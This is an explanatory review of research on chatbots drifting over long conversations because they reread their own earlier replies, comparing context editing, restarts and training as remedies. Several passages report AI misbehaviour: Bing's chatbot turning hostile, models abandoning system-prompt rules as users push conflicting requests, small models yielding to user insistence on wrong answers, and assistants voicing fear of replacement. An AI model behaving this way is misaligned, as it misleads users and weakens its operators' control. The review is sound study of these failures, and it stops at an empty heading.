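# Can training or context editing stop a language model from drifting on its own earlier replies?

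## What is self-conditioned drift, and what can a remedy change?

Self-conditioned drift occurs when a chatbot goes wrong over a long conversation because its earlier replies influence its later ones. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each new reply, the model rereads the conversation so far, including its own replies. A mistake in one of those replies, a wrong guess about what the user wants or a shift in tone can push later replies in the same direction. Remedies either edit the text the model rereads or train the model to be less influenced by it. Most of the controlled evidence concerns task errors and assigned characters in small models with openly published weights, so it may not apply to the default character of a commercial assistant.

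### How a reply becomes input

A chat model keeps nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI's developer documentation describes requests to its models the same way. If a user asks three questions, the third request contains all three questions and the model's first two answers. Each request usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

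Both companies also offer to store the conversation so the developer sends only the newest message. This does not shorten what the model reads, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

The transcript is therefore ordinary text, and anyone who controls the request can change it. Anthropic tells developers that they may insert synthetic replies that Claude never wrote. The model has no other record of the conversation to check them against. Researchers insert errors into a history to study the effects, and many of the remedies remove errors from it.

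The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it holds a million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for its others. The same page describes "context rot", a loss of accuracy and recall as the token count grows. So a long conversation can deteriorate because of its length, whatever the earlier replies contain. When a conversation nears the limit, software can replace its older part with a summary (compaction), and some chat applications drop the oldest messages.

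Many models write a reasoning trace, text for their own use, before the visible answer. Anthropic's interface keeps old traces in the transcript by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward and strips them for earlier models in those lines. So on the newer models, self-generated history (the model's own earlier replies, in the form it rereads them) can include old reasoning as well as old answers.

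### From rereading to drift

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use "self-conditioning" to mean that models err more often when the context already contains their own errors. They showed this by planting wrong answers in the history of a simple adding task, which let them separate the effect from that of length. They suggest that the effect comes from training, because a language model mostly learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a transcript full of wrong answers, that may well be another wrong answer.

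Self-conditioning can also mean, more broadly, any effect of a model's earlier replies on its later ones. Much of this effect is useful. For example, a model that keeps the same variable names through three rounds of programming is conditioning on its own replies, and the user wants it to. Drift is a lasting, unwanted move away from correct, instructed or in-character behaviour over the turns of a conversation. It counts as self-conditioned only if the model's own replies cause it, rather than the user's words or the length of the text.

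### Three things that get called drift

The simplest kind of drift is a task error caused by carrying over part of an earlier reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked for code built on UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data into a few dimensions, and some turns later asked to replace it with t-SNE, a different method. With the old reply in its context, the model copied a distance measure from the UMAP code into the new program, which introduced a bug. Without the old reply, the model wrote correct code.

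Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and they include hallucinations and habits of style that spread from one reply to the next. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for any outdated or contradictory material in the transcript. This includes requests the user has since changed, such as a novelist's first idea of a character's motives. A model that follows an old request is making a mistake, but the mistake doesn't come from its own earlier replies.

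A second kind of drift comes from an outdated reading of what the user wants, and it can happen even if every answer was right when the model gave it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took problems that models can solve in one complete message (FULL) and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece (SHARDED). One problem begins by asking how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours, which fits everything it has read. The melting cuts Jay's net rate to 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on both the answers and the assumptions.

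A reading can also be wrong from the start. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives an example in which a traveller says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m. Every flight it proposes from then on is wrong. When the traveller refuses, the assistant can tell that something has failed, but not which of several earlier interpretations is at fault. The paper therefore separates the conversation itself, where the traveller's sentence remains correct throughout, from the assistant's working state, which is its accumulated interpretation of the conversation.

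Deleting the model's replies removes any misreading they contain, but the model must then interpret the same sentence again, and as Morosini and colleagues point out, a restart may fail in the same way. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and attributes the whole multi-turn decline to a gap between what users intend and what models infer. If this is right, a remedy aimed only at old replies leaves part of the cause in place.

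Persona drift is a change in character, values or manner, but papers define it relative to different baselines. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term for a model's progressive divergence from an assigned role, such as a character described in the system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it for movement away from the personality that the provider specified. An assigned role is set by the text the model reads, while the default personality comes mainly from post-training, when developers teach a model that can imitate many characters to play the helpful assistant.

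*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models' default personality by asking for their favourite programming language, a question unrelated to the work at hand. In a fresh chat the model said it had no preference, but after a long coding session it chose Python. The paper counts this as drift because the style of response changed relative to a matched context, without assuming that the model has a lasting self. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a real coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone cannot explain the drop.

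It is unclear whether the models' own replies caused the shift in style. The session included user messages and tool output as well as replies, and all 23 models received the same Claude Code session, so for most of them the earlier replies came from another company's model. Shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the style about as much.

A second result gives more direct evidence of the user's influence. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of three open models that tracks how assistant-like the model's behaviour is. They measured the models' positions along it during simulated conversations. The user's latest message predicted the position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends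 more on what the user has just written than on the model's position a turn earlier. They note that the user's message is a response to the conversation so far, so earlier replies could still affect the position through it.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites earlier work for another possible cause of drift from assigned roles: the system prompt may lose influence as the text after it grows. None of these results rules out self-conditioned persona drift, but the evidence that the model's own replies are the cause is much stronger for task errors than for persona drift.

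### Two levers

One lever is context management, which changes what the model reads and leaves the model alone. The bluntest form is a restart. Short of that, software or the user can delete some of the model's replies, rewrite them or replace them with a summary. Huang and colleagues tested four reduced histories, from which one can see the range:

- every user message, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
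- every user message, with a placeholder where each reply stood
- only the last exchange
- nothing but the current message

Context management can also add text. Ding and colleagues insert a short scripted exchange that restates the model's role and demonstrates the expected format. Because context management works on a model that someone else has trained, it is the approach users and application developers mostly use.

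The other remedy is further training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example replies and adjust the weights to make them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more probable. Distillation trains one model to match the predictions of another, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model given a better context, such as a history with its earlier mistakes removed.

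Developers also have to choose whose text the model trains on. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, in situations that its own outputs lead to (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs). Off-policy data come from people or another model. The choice matters for drift because a conversation written by a careful person seldom contains the mistakes this particular model makes, so it gives the model little practice in recovering from them.

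In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect conversations in which a model fails at a problem it can solve when given in one complete message. They then sample new final replies from the model and reward them for being correct and for being close to what the original model would have written if given the whole problem at once. The training targets task errors and outdated interpretations of the problem, not changes in the model's character.

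Some methods don't fit neatly into either editing the transcript or training the weights. Reasoning before answering puts new text between the old replies and the next one, but how well a model reasons depends on its training. Lu and colleagues limit how far the model's internal activations can move from their usual assistant-like range while it runs, which changes neither the transcript nor the weights.

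### Prevent, repair or disconnect

An example with invented numbers shows why a remedy's effect on a conversation matters, whatever method it uses. Suppose each reply is either good or bad, and only the previous reply affects the next. A good reply is followed by a bad one 2% of the time, and a bad reply by another bad one 90% of the time, so the model recovers from a bad reply 10% of the time.

In the long run, the model must switch from good turns to bad ones as often as it recovers. If *b* is the share of bad turns, *e* the chance of a new error after a good turn and *r* the chance of recovery after a bad one, then (1 − *b*) × *e* = *b* × *r*, which gives *b* = *e* / (*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.1, *b* is 0.02 / 0.12, or 16.7%. The model is wrong in one turn out of six, even though it makes a new error after only one in fifty good turns, because each error starts a run of bad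 turns that lasts ten turns on average.

| Remedy | Good turn, then bad | Bad turn, then bad | Bad turns in the long run | Average bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 90% | 16.7% | 10 turns |
| Prevent: halve new errors | 1% | 90% | 9.1% | 10 turns |
| Repair: raise recovery to 50% | 2% | 50% | 3.8% | 2 turns |
| Disconnect: cut the link between turns | 2% | 2% | 2% | about 1 turn |

Prevention helps least here. To match the repaired model, it would have to cut the rate of new errors from 2% of turns to 0.4%. Training a model to ask for a missing detail instead of guessing is prevention. Deleting a faulty reply is repair, and so is training a model to correct itself when the user objects. Restarting the conversation disconnects the model from its earlier replies, as does removing them all from the history. Training could in principle do the same by teaching the model to answer as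 though those replies were gone.

The last row makes disconnection look better than it is, because it assumes that the old replies were useless. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, the user asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." A model that cannot see its earlier list cannot tell which reference the user means. If such losses raised the error rate on every turn from 2% to 5%, disconnection would still do better than prevention (9.1%), but it would now do worse than repair.

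Starting from a good turn, the chance of a bad one is still only 12% after ten turns and 15.4% after twenty, so a test on short conversations would also understate how much the remedies help in long ones.

The most doubtful assumption is that one bad turn causes the next. Bad replies also come in runs when the subject is hard, or when the user keeps returning to it. In the therapy-like conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, one emotional message is probably followed by another, which could keep the model out of character even if all its earlier replies were deleted. If the user's side produced the entire 90%, cutting the link to old replies would leave the share of bad turns at 16.7%. Conversation logs look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires holding the user's words fixed, changing the model's replies and running the next turn again.

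## How much of the decline in long conversations comes from the model's own replies?

The best-known figure for the decline comes from Laban and colleagues, who found that performance dropped by an average of 39% when models received a task piece by piece over several turns (SHARDED) instead of in one complete message (FULL). This drop includes the effects of everything that differs between the two conditions, including the scattered information, the extra text and the model's own replies. Later experiments that keep the user's words fixed and change only the replies show that the replies cause part of the decline. The size of that part varies widely between tasks and models, and sometimes the earlier replies help.

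### How large the drop is

Laban and colleagues used 600 problems from six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. In SHARDED, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the problem per turn, in its own words. Fifteen models attempted the problems ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

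The 39% is a relative drop, so a fall from 90 to 45 counts the same as a fall from 30 to 15. Every model did worse, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the two that reason before answering.

Rewording the problems explains little of the decline. In the CONCAT control, the model received the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and its scores averaged 95% of those in FULL. Splitting a problem over just two messages was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable. In a translation task, however, neither model did worse over several turns than when it saw the whole document at once. Each turn added two sentences, and the model had to translate everything so far. The scores probably held up because new sentences don't make the earlier translation wrong. In the other tasks, a new piece of information can change the whole answer.

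Most of the drop is a loss of consistency. Across ten attempts at the same problem, a model's best results (the 90th percentile) were 16% lower in SHARDED than in FULL, while the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, helped little: with it at zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap was still about 30 points. Laban and colleagues explain that one different token early on can change the rest of the conversation. A failed conversation may well succeed on a second try without any remedy, which complicates the experiments described below.

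Two further conditions give a rough idea of how much the earlier conversation lowers scores. In RECAP, the user ends a SHARDED conversation by restating every piece in one message. In SNOWBALL, each user message repeats all the pieces so far. The scores below are averages over the code, database, maths and tool-calling tasks.

| Condition | What the user provides | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
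| FULL | The original problem in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| RECAP | One piece per turn, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | One new piece per turn, plus all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In both CONCAT and RECAP, the model answers right after reading the whole problem in one message, but in RECAP that message follows an earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. These drops are about half of the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED, so collecting the information in one message recovers about half of the loss. The other half comes from something in the earlier conversation, which could be the model's own wrong answers or the scattered user messages. The comparison can't separate these, and it covers only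 two models, both from 2024.

### Length or errors?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that little except the history could cause a decline. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

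To test whether the model gets worse at individual steps, they scored each turn relative to the total before it, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the model reports 60 instead of 57, and the next word is worth −64. If it then replies −4, that turn counts as correct because 60 − 64 = −4. Without this rule, a single mistake would make every later turn count as an error.

They then replaced the model's earlier totals with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The words the user supplied and the length of the conversation stayed the same. When all the earlier totals were right, only length could cause a decline. Smaller models declined, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100.

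Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the earlier totals rose, including in the three largest models. So on this task, larger models handle length better, but errors in their own history still reduce their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected.

This is the clearest evidence that errors in a history cause further errors, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to the decline in an ordinary conversation. Sinha and colleagues planted errors at rates they chose, whereas in practice the rate depends on the model. They compare the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. The prompt contains a few correct examples, and a long run of wrong totals may act as a larger set of examples from which the model learns to answer wrongly.

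Another of their tests used the model Gemma 3 12B's own errors. The fewer recent turns the model could see, the longer it kept its totals right. But this test changes the length of the context as well as the errors in it. It also relies on a special feature of the task, that each step needs only the last total.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own. They read annotated records of failed runs and picked out those where the agent seemed to repeat or build on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that such runs make up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (shopping on a simulated site).

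These percentages are much weaker evidence than the adding task because they come from reading the records, and nobody changed a history to see whether the agent would then succeed. An agent may repeat a mistake because it keeps meeting the same obstacle. Sinha and colleagues themselves say that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### Blanking out the replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how earlier replies affect performance on ordinary tasks. They repeated the comparison of FULL and SHARDED on the same six kinds of task with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. All five scored lower in SHARDED, with losses ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 (Luna) to 22.4 (Qwen) and averaging 18.6. Grok scored highest in FULL, but Luna lost the least in SHARDED.

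They then replaced every model reply except the last in the finished SHARDED conversations with the word "Acknowledged", left the user messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1) is about a seventh of the average loss.

The 2.7 points are a net effect, because blanking a reply removes its useful content along with its mistakes. The model's replies may therefore cause more than a seventh of the decline. The placeholder could also do harm, since a model that appears to have answered "Acknowledged" five times in a row may take that as the expected style. Li and colleagues present the replacement as a way to diagnose the decline and don't recommend it as a remedy.

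To test whether the gain came from the shorter text, Li and colleagues repeated the placeholder "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. On a sample of 264 conversations covering all the models and tasks, the single word raised scores by 6.9 points and the padded version by 6.8. The gain is larger than in the full set, but the sample is small and the interval is wide (2.4 to 11.5 points for the single word).

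The difference between the two versions is close to zero, with an interval from −3.9 to 3.5 points. Shortening the text could therefore account for up to about half of the gain, although the data contain no evidence that it does. Repeated filler is also unusual text, so the control tests little beyond simple shortening.

Two other papers found benefits from the same kind of edit. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy on SHARDED maths problems partly recovers when they leave out the model's earlier replies. *IHDec* (2026) studied conversations where the user's requests conflict with the system prompt. Models followed the system prompt less and less over the turns, and replacing their earlier replies with neutral filler such as "I understand." reduced the decline. The paper suggests that a reply in the format the user asked for acts as an example, which the model copies even though the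 system prompt forbids that format.

### Why a small average can hide large effects

Four of the six tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. In those tasks, blanking the model's replies changed the outcome of 498 of 1,924 conversations, about one in four. It turned 303 of the 595 failures into successes and 195 of the 1,329 successes into failures, for a net gain of 108 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. The edit reversed half of the failures and only 15% of the successes, but there were more than twice as many successes.

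The effects also differ by task. Blanking the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tool calls and lowered them by 13.3 points on Python functions. Li and colleagues don't explain the contrast, but a half-finished program may be useful to build on, while an early tool call based on incomplete information may mostly get in the way.

The results also varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points, which means the other four gained about 7 points on average. The overall figure weights every model-task pair equally, so a different choice of models or tasks could have produced a much larger gain or a loss.

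In *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with conversations of 12 to 76 turns, keeping the assistant's earlier replies in the history helped models remember facts the user had mentioned in passing. For example, a user might mention owning a cat and, dozens of turns later, ask for flowers for the home. A good answer avoids lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

In another kind of task, the user keeps revising values, such as subscription prices. Models did better on these tasks when the history included only the user's messages, because old replies contain values that the user has since changed. Removing the replies made little difference when models had to wait until certain conditions were met before acting.

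Replies can matter in other formats too. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) studied conversations that combine several media. Neutralizing the history lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-Omni, on one group of questions by 2.6 points when the questions were open and 13.2 points when they were multiple-choice.

This suggests that a remedy should remove only the harmful replies. In Li and colleagues' results on the right-or-wrong tasks, blanking the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 1,924 conversations from failures into successes. Someone who could tell in advance which conversations to blank could therefore gain up to 15.7 points, against 5.6 points from blanking them all. But some of the 303 would probably have succeeded on a second try with their history intact. Chance should affect the 5.6-point average much less, because it also turns some successes into failures.

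The 2.7-point average could understate blanking's benefit for a different reason. The simulation by Laban and colleagues ends a conversation as soon as the model gives a right answer. If Li and colleagues kept this rule, every successful conversation in their data ends with a reply that happened to be right. Regenerating that reply would sometimes produce a wrong answer even without any edit, which would lower the measured benefit.

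### Editing one reply at a time

Blanking every reply can't show which one caused the decline, so Li and colleagues replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model regenerate all later replies to the recorded user messages. They did this for each reply except the last in 237 conversations. In each of these conversations, the model had solved the problem in FULL and failed in SHARDED or, in the two tasks with graded scores, had scored at least 10 points lower in SHARDED.

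In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these edits raised the score. On average, editing made no difference at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation, raised the score at 31.5% and lowered it at 10.8%. In 100 of the 151 conversations, more than one edit helped, so often no single reply decided the outcome. How close a reply was to the end had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so the harmful replies could not be found from their position.

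The 63.7% overstates the share of failures that the model's own replies cause, because each conversation got about six edits and only one had to succeed. Suppose that an edit has no real effect, but that rewriting the rest of a failed conversation succeeds by luck one time in ten. Then the chance of at least one success in six tries is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. In the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the actual figure was 48.4% (76 of 157 conversations). The one-in-ten rate is invented, but a rate that low would be enough to produce a similar result.

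The rest of the 63.7% comes from the graded tasks, captions and summaries, where any improvement in the score counts as a success. At least one edit helped in 75 of those 80 conversations. Small random changes in wording often raise such a score a little, but ignoring gains of a point or less only lowers the count to 72.

Selecting conversations that went badly adds to the problem. Some may have failed through bad luck, and those tend to do better when rerun, whatever the edit. In the right-or-wrong tasks the score was already zero, so no edit could lower it. All the harmful edits must therefore come from the graded tasks, where they make up about a third of positions. Because of this selection, the average gain of 14.8 points from editing one reply is weak evidence of what such edits would do in conversations that are going well.

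Li and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to rerun the same conversations without any edit and count how many recover. They did repeat the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations. In 43 of them, all three runs gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged). If the improvements were pure luck, they would rarely repeat like this.

However, these runs used temperature zero, where a model that reads the same text usually gives a similar answer. The repeats therefore show that the edited conversation often leads to the same new outcome, but any small change to the text might also have changed the outcome. Replacing a reply with a paraphrase of itself would test this. Until someone runs such a control, the effect of blanking every reply is better evidence of how much self-generated history matters, because it doesn't depend on picking failures or on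 having several tries.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay reuses the user's messages unchanged, although the simulated user wrote them in response to the original replies. A message that refers to a blanked reply no longer makes sense, so blanking replies appears to help less than improving them would.

Earlier replies can also do harm by changing what the user writes next. The user may accept a wrong assumption or spend the next message arguing with it. The replay keeps the recorded user messages, so it can't measure any gain from the different messages a better reply would have prompted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for the recorded messages. The replay may therefore understate the benefit of a remedy that prevents bad replies from the start.

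It also isn't clear how far these results apply to persona drift. Scores for correct code or tool calls don't measure changes in tone or values. If the default persona depends as much on the user's latest message as Lu and colleagues' results suggest, editing the model's earlier replies may reduce persona drift less than it reduces task errors.

An agent's mistake may continue to have effects even after it is removed from the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, note that researchers have shown self-conditioning only with planted histories, in tasks where the model's actions change nothing outside the conversation. They took 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When they corrected the value in the history but left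 the wrong one in the plan, the share of upcoming entries that the new model got right fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the mistake in the history and added a note with the correct value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. The two models were continuing other models' work, so the experiment concerns errors in a history generally and not only a model's own.

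## Does starting the conversation afresh work?

Starting afresh works well against task errors if the new chat contains everything the user has asked for. A blank restart removes the model's mistakes but also information it needs. Asking a model to ignore the earlier conversation is much less effective than removing it. There is less evidence on personas. In one experiment on how commercial assistants describe themselves, fresh chats made little difference on average because the behaviour was already present in the first answer.

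### What a restart removes and keeps

Opening a new chat removes both the model's earlier replies and the user's earlier messages. If the user restates all the requirements in the first message of the new chat, their earlier messages are kept in condensed form and only the replies are removed. Software can restart the chat this way automatically when it detects signs that the conversation is going wrong. A cap on turns ends every chat after a fixed number of exchanges, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

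In February 2023, Microsoft limited chats with its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, after users published long conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love for them. The company said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It began to raise the limits within days.

Limiting the length of chats helps in the invented example from the first section, where one turn in six is bad in a long chat. If every chat began with a good reply and ended after five turns, only about 3.5% of turns would be bad. A limit helps less when the user reveals a task piece by piece, since Laban and colleagues found models unreliable after only two messages. It also cuts off conversations that are going well.

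Starting afresh makes replies worse when the next message depends on earlier ones. Huang and colleagues had four models reply to messages from real conversations while seeing only the user's latest message. A GPT-5 judge rated these replies substantially worse than those written with the full history. But 36.4% of the user messages made sense on their own, and a restart might not have hurt the replies to those.

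Models can't be relied on to spot those moments themselves. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models, at each user message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns still mattered. No earlier turns matter right after a change of topic, but in question-and-answer conversations Llama 3.1 8B still listed some at 88% of the changes, while GPT-4o and o3 did so at fewer than 1%. In casual chats, GPT-4o-mini listed old turns at every change and o3 at 31%. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation. The test didn't measure how much the old turns would have harmed the models' replies.

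A milder restart continues from an earlier point in the conversation, keeping everything before that point. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested this in 30 scenarios with deliberately distracting material. The method cut context length by 58.1% but improved response quality by only 2.5%.

### Repeating the requirements, or telling the model to forget

Laban and colleagues advise users who are stuck to open a new chat and put all their requirements in one message. Their CONCAT control comes close to testing this advice because it puts all the pieces in one message, and it scored nearly as well as FULL. A real user may get worse results, since they could forget a requirement that CONCAT would include.

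When the user repeats the requirements inside the old chat, the model recovers less of the loss. It recovers about half if the user restates everything once at the end (RECAP). If the user restates everything at every turn (SNOWBALL), GPT-4o-mini recovers 31% and GPT-4o recovers 18%. Laban and colleagues point out that RECAP is unrealistic, because a system can't know in advance which message will be the last.

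A user can also stay in the same chat and tell the model to disregard what came before. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested this on seven small open models with two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. A scripted user insisted on a wrong answer over several turns, then asked the model to ignore the pressure and answer factually. On questions about common misconceptions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, still gave the wrong answer a probability 0.50 higher than it did in a clean chat.

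Shnaidman counted a remedy as successful only if accuracy and four other measures returned close to their values in a clean chat. Remedies that left the user's pressure in the history, such as a retraction by the user or a firmer system instruction, succeeded in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Removing the pressure succeeded in all 14, which is nearly guaranteed because the model then reads almost the same text as in the clean chat. The drift came from the user's insistence rather than the model's own replies, but the result shows that text can still influence a model after an instruction to ignore it.

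### Restarting when a signal fires

A user may not notice that a conversation has gone wrong, so *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to restart it. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how spread out they are. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. ERGO averages the entropy over each reply and restarts the conversation when the average rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next.

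Khalid and colleagues set a threshold for each model based on its behaviour on about 80 examples drawn from school maths problems. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such problems when each is given in a single message, so they set its threshold at the 90th percentile of the rises they observed. When a rise exceeds the threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, without using its own earlier replies. A new instance that has read nothing else answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

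Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO on five of the six SHARDED tasks, all but summarization, with five models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. They report an average improvement of 56.6% over ordinary SHARDED conversations. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged here over the five models. The last column, which the paper labels FULL, gives the CONCAT scores from Laban and colleagues.

| Task | SHARDED | SHARDED with ERGO | All pieces in one message |
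|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 49.0 | 66.3 | 61.6 |
| Database queries | 37.5 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| Tool calls | 52.0 | 76.9 | 89.4 |
| Table captions | 21.1 | 24.1 | 32.4 |
| School maths | 57.4 | 83.4 | 84.5 |

ERGO outscores even the single message on code and database queries. Khalid and colleagues suggest that it combines the clarity of a single prompt with the benefits of working step by step. A simpler explanation is that, outside the caption task, a conversation counts as solved if any reply is right, so a model that answers several times has more chances than one that answers once.

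The timing of restarts seems to matter, though the evidence comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 50 problems per task. On tool calls, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 restarts. Restarting at random gained 4.5 points and restarting every five messages gained 8.5, even though both used more restarts. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points and restarting every five messages gained 26.1, but ERGO restarted 96 times against 44, so some of its advantage may come from restarting more often.

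The larger models' gains are harder to explain. GPT-4o restarted only about once every 51 user messages, and a problem has about six, so at most about 12% of its conversations included a restart. Even if every restart had turned a complete failure into a complete success, its average score could have risen by only about 12 points, but it rose by more than 20. Restarts may have been far more frequent on some tasks than the average of one per 51 messages.

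Khalid and colleagues also took the SHARDED scores from Laban and colleagues' published results instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the two sets of simulations could account for part of the gain. The evidence is more convincing for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, which restarted about once per problem and improved by more than 20 points.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) uses a second model, the analyzer, to decide when to restart the conversation. Before each reply, the analyzer writes a specification of the task from the user's messages alone and compares the assistant's earlier replies with it. If it finds a serious problem, the software replaces the conversation with the specification, a restatement of any work the analyzer judged correct, and the user's latest message. The default version usually does not intervene on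 the first two user messages and restarts at most three times per conversation.

The researchers tested it on SHARDED problems that they had selected for difficulty, and regenerated only the final reply. On code, the success rate rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. But the analyzer flagged a problem in 94% to 99% of its checks on these problems, so it hardly distinguished good conversations from bad ones. The gain must come mostly from rebuilding the request, which a plain restart with the requirements restated also does.

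### A fresh chat for every question

All of these tests scored answers as right or wrong. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restarts change how assistants talk about themselves. The researchers interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini through the companies' consumer products, asking questions such as "If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?" Many answers described training as punishment or expressed shame or a fear of replacement. The researchers checked each answer for eleven such themes without seeing the condition labels.

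The experiment divided 200 sessions equally among eight conditions, which combined two kinds of interview (therapy or autobiography), two levels of interviewer warmth, and two ways of handling the conversation history. Half the sessions kept all the questions in one conversation, while the other half put each question in a new chat with the same opening instructions. The products' memory features were off.

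Averaged over the products, keeping the conversation history made little difference. The continuous sessions contained slightly more of the themes, by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions, so the pattern was present before there was any history.

The conversation history affected later answers. Over ten questions, the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question in continuous sessions and fell by 0.037 per question in fresh chats. The fall presumably comes from the questions themselves, since a fresh chat has no earlier answers to respond to. Both conditions used the same questions in the same order, so the difference between the slopes, 0.081 themes per question, is a fair estimate of the history's effect. It adds up to about 0.7 of a theme between the first and tenth questions. Nobody has tested whether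 the difference would keep growing in a much longer conversation.

On the last question, which the interviewer asked after two unrelated tasks, fresh chats produced 75.2% as many themes as continuous sessions. This figure probably overstates the benefit of restarting, because the question began "Now, returning to the earlier conversation" and a fresh chat had no earlier conversation to return to. On that question, ChatGPT and Grok produced clearly more themes with the full history, while Gemini produced about the same number either way.

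This is some of the most direct evidence about restarts and the character of deployed assistants, but it concerns a role that the interviewer set up on purpose. Each fresh chat began with the instructions for that role, so the restart removed the model's earlier answers but not the user's request for this kind of answer. The results provide little evidence about drift that starts by itself halfway through ordinary work.

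### What survives a restart

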